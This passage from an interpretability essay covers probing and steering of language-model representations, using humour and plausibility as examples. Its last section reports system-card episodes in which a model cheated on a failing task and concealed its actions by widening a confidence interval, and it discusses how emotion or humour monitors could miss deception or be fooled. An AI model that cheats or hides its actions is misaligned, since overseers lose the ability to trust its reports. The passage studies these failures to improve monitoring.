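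$$-e_x + e_{g^{-1}(y)} + u_{g(x)} - u_y.$$

Here $e_x$ is the direction for the subject just read, and $e_{g^{-1}(y)}$ is the direction for the subject that $y$ actually belongs to. The direction $u_{g(x)}$ raises the score of the correct attribute, and $u_y$ raises the score of the attribute just read.

If $y$ is correct, the sum cancels to zero. If $y$ is wrong, four perpendicular vectors of length 1 remain, so the sum has a squared length of 4. Which four remain depends on the pair, so there is not yet a common direction for "false".

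The model then rescales the whole vector to length 1. Suppose the vector also has a fixed part of length 2, the same for every pair. For a true pair, the rest of the vector is zero, so the fixed part has length 1 after rescaling. For a false pair, the rest has squared length 4, so the total squared length is 4 + 4 = 8 and the fixed part shrinks to 2/√8, or about 0.71. A probe can now distinguish true pairs from false ones using a single direction, even though the comparison that produces this difference uses directions for every subject and attribute the model has learned.

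The summary's share of the variance does not measure its importance either. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, describe a small network that learned to classify the same inputs by two properties, one a simple linear function of the input and the other highly non-linear. The network classified new examples perfectly by both properties, and its last step was a linear classification for both. Yet the linear property accounted for over 50% of the variance just before that step, and the non-linear one for about 5%. A plot of the first principal components showed clear clusters for the linear property and almost nothing for the non-linear one.

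Part of the gap arose because networks learn easy properties first. When the researchers trained the network on the hard property first, the gap narrowed. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), which reports the original experiments, found similar biases across many models and training methods, though some combinations of architecture, training method and task reversed them. If recognising a joke is harder than recognising its topic, a humour signal may account for little of the variance even in a model that depends on it.

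A researcher would have to trace what produces the summary to learn how many dimensions the computation uses. For a pun, that means finding where the model retrieves the word's two meanings and where it compares them. Counting the dimensions at the final full stop would miss both steps.

### Why a high count does not rule out a concept

A high count also does not imply that a model lacks a concept. Lampinen and colleagues point out that a network can compute a non-linear property in several ways, and can use more than one of them at once.

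The earlier example in which a sentence is funny when its wording and topic clash shows how this raises the count. One way to detect a clash is to add up two signals, "formal but not serious" and "serious but not formal". Another is to take "formal or serious" and subtract "formal and serious". A network that does both has four numbers:

| Sentence | Formal, not serious | Serious, not formal | Formal or serious | Formal and serious |
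|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informal, silly topic | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Formal, silly topic (funny) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Informal, serious topic (funny) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Formal, serious topic | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The four hidden states span three dimensions. But the sum of the first two numbers in each state is 1 for every funny sentence and 0 for every other sentence, so the network represents the clash perfectly. The extra dimensions come from how the network detects the clash.

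A high count can also come from noise, varied texts, or a concept that does not split into simpler parts, such as the days of the week, which can be represented as a circle. It would be better evidence that a model lacks a concept if neither linear nor non-linear probes beat chance on well-matched examples and the model's behaviour did not depend on the property.

### Comparing the model with human judgements

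Even an abstract direction that separates jokes from other texts may not match how people classify them. If a model understood humour as people do, it should be least certain about the texts readers disagree on. Most probing studies cannot test this, because they give each text one correct label and treat disagreement between readers as error.

Lepori and colleagues ran a test of this kind for plausibility. They used four categories: probable (chilling a drink with ice), improbable (with snow), impossible (with fire) and inconceivable (with yesterday). They took the mean difference between each pair of neighbouring categories, which gave three vectors, and scored every sentence along each one. A logistic regression then used a sentence's three scores to predict what share of people had chosen each category for it. The regression was trained without the sentence being predicted.

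The table shows some results for Gemma-2-9B on sentences that people judged possible or impossible. The last column comes from a regression on the model's sentence probabilities.

| Event | People who called it possible | Predicted from the vectors | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| Cleaning a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| Staying awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
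| Staying awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

The vectors generally did better than sentence probability, principal components and random directions on three sets of human judgements. They also came closer to predicting which sentences people disagreed about.

All three vectors were necessary for the dataset in which people chose among the four categories. This is weak evidence that plausibility has three dimensions, because a logistic regression with four categories can use at most three directions. Fewer vectors were enough for the two datasets with two possible answers, where such a regression always uses a single direction.

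The match may show only that the models and people respond to similar features of events. The researchers' follow-up partly fits that reading. Scores along the probable–improbable vector correlated with how likely people considered the events, and scores along the impossible–inconceivable vector correlated with how easily people could imagine them. But people may themselves judge plausibility by likelihood and imaginability, in which case using the same features would be part of understanding plausibility in the same way. The test cannot show whether the models use these features for the same reasons people do. The researchers offer only preliminary evidence that the vectors can steer what the models write.

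For humour, a researcher could ask many people whether each text is funny and predict the share who say yes, holding out whole joke templates for testing instead of single jokes. The predictions should be more accurate than predictions based on offensiveness, topic and how surprising the last word is. They should also be accurate when tested separately on groups of readers with different tastes, since a model could match the average across readers without matching any actual reader.

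### Information that the model does not report

A probe can correctly classify a request that the language model itself gets wrong. When Choo and colleagues asked the four models to classify the same requests, with four examples in the prompt, the models got all three properties right 54% to 69% of the time. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probe was right and the model's answer wrong on 29.6% of requests, and the reverse was true on 3.6%.

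The comparison favours the probes, which learned the researchers' definitions from 1,600 labelled requests. Some of these definitions are conventions. For instance, "Find a hotel" counts as changing nothing, even if the user plans to book a room. Choo and colleagues say other prompts or further training might close the gap. They did not test whether the models use the information when choosing a tool.

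*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* used interventions to separate what a model can report from what it otherwise uses. For every token in the vocabulary, the researchers computed a vector at each layer that captures the average effect, over 1,000 prompts, of a small change in the hidden state on the chance that the model produces that token now or later. They then wrote the vector for a concept, such as a sport, as a combination of up to 16 of these token vectors plus a remainder.

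The first part accounted for a median of only 6% to 7% of the concept vector's variance. The researchers asked the model to think of an item from a category and name it, then swapped in part of a different item's vector. Swapping the first part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder, scaled to the same size. Some of this advantage comes from the method, because the researchers chose the token vectors for their effect on the model's words.

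In a more surprising experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped its vector for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then answered French when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when it had to continue the passage. It evidently did so using information about the language that the swap had not changed.

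Similarly, when Claude continued a text with fixed-width lines, it broke the lines in the right place, but the words that these token vectors picked out included no numbers. Numbers appeared only when the researchers asked about the length of a line.

A model could use the information that a text is a joke to predict a laugh in the next sentence, yet fail to identify the text as a joke or explain why it is one. A successful probe would not reveal this failure. A model that answers "Is this a joke?" incorrectly may still have the information in its hidden states. Any claim that a model understands humour as people do therefore needs evidence from both its answers and its hidden states.

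The split also affects the count of dimensions, because effective rank depends on variance. If humour resembles the concepts in this study, most of the variance lies in the part that the model cannot readily report. However, the method covers only concepts that a single token can name, so the remainder may also contain some reportable information.

### Monitoring and steering

Monitoring a property that takes up few dimensions requires little compute, since each direction needs only one dot product per token. Such a property also seems easy to control. Ravfogel and colleagues added three times the mean difference between true and false statements to the hidden states of Llama-3-8B at layer 11. This tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after several misleading false sentences.

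Monitoring is reliable, however, only if the direction still tracks the property when the texts change. Choo and colleagues' probes lost about a third of their accuracy when the wording was misleading, even though the number of directions stayed the same. Steering also requires the model's behaviour to depend on the direction, which an accurate probe does not guarantee.

Peiris describes a case where this uncertainty matters for safety. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports that a "desperation" vector became more active as the model failed at a task, and less active once it found a way to cheat. If desperation causes the cheating, then monitoring it and steering the model towards calm could help. If the vector only reflects the model's situation, steering might change the tone of the text without changing the decision to cheat.

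Peiris favours the second explanation. In earlier experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated more both when steered towards desperation and when steered away from calm. It didn't sound desperate in the first case, but it sounded agitated in the second. This is not strong evidence, because a hidden state can affect a decision without showing in the wording, as the Spanish passage showed for language. The idea that a model responds to its situation could also fit almost any result.

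The more useful part of Peiris's argument is a test of the emotion vectors on episodes in the system card where the model hid what it was doing. In one episode, it widened a confidence interval so that its result would not look suspicious. The researchers analysed these episodes with sparse autoencoder features for concealment, but reported no emotion scores for them. If those scores were flat while the concealment features were active, an emotion monitor would have missed the deception. The 171 emotion vectors cannot detect anything that lies at right angles to all of them, however well they work on emotional stories.

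A humour monitor would need similar tests before anyone relied on it. For example, a moderation system might treat threats more leniently when the writer seems to be joking. If the direction it used to detect humour actually tracked casual wording or laughing emojis, the system would let real threats through, and people could learn to add those cues deliberately. The test set should include serious threats worded like jokes and jokes worded like threats.
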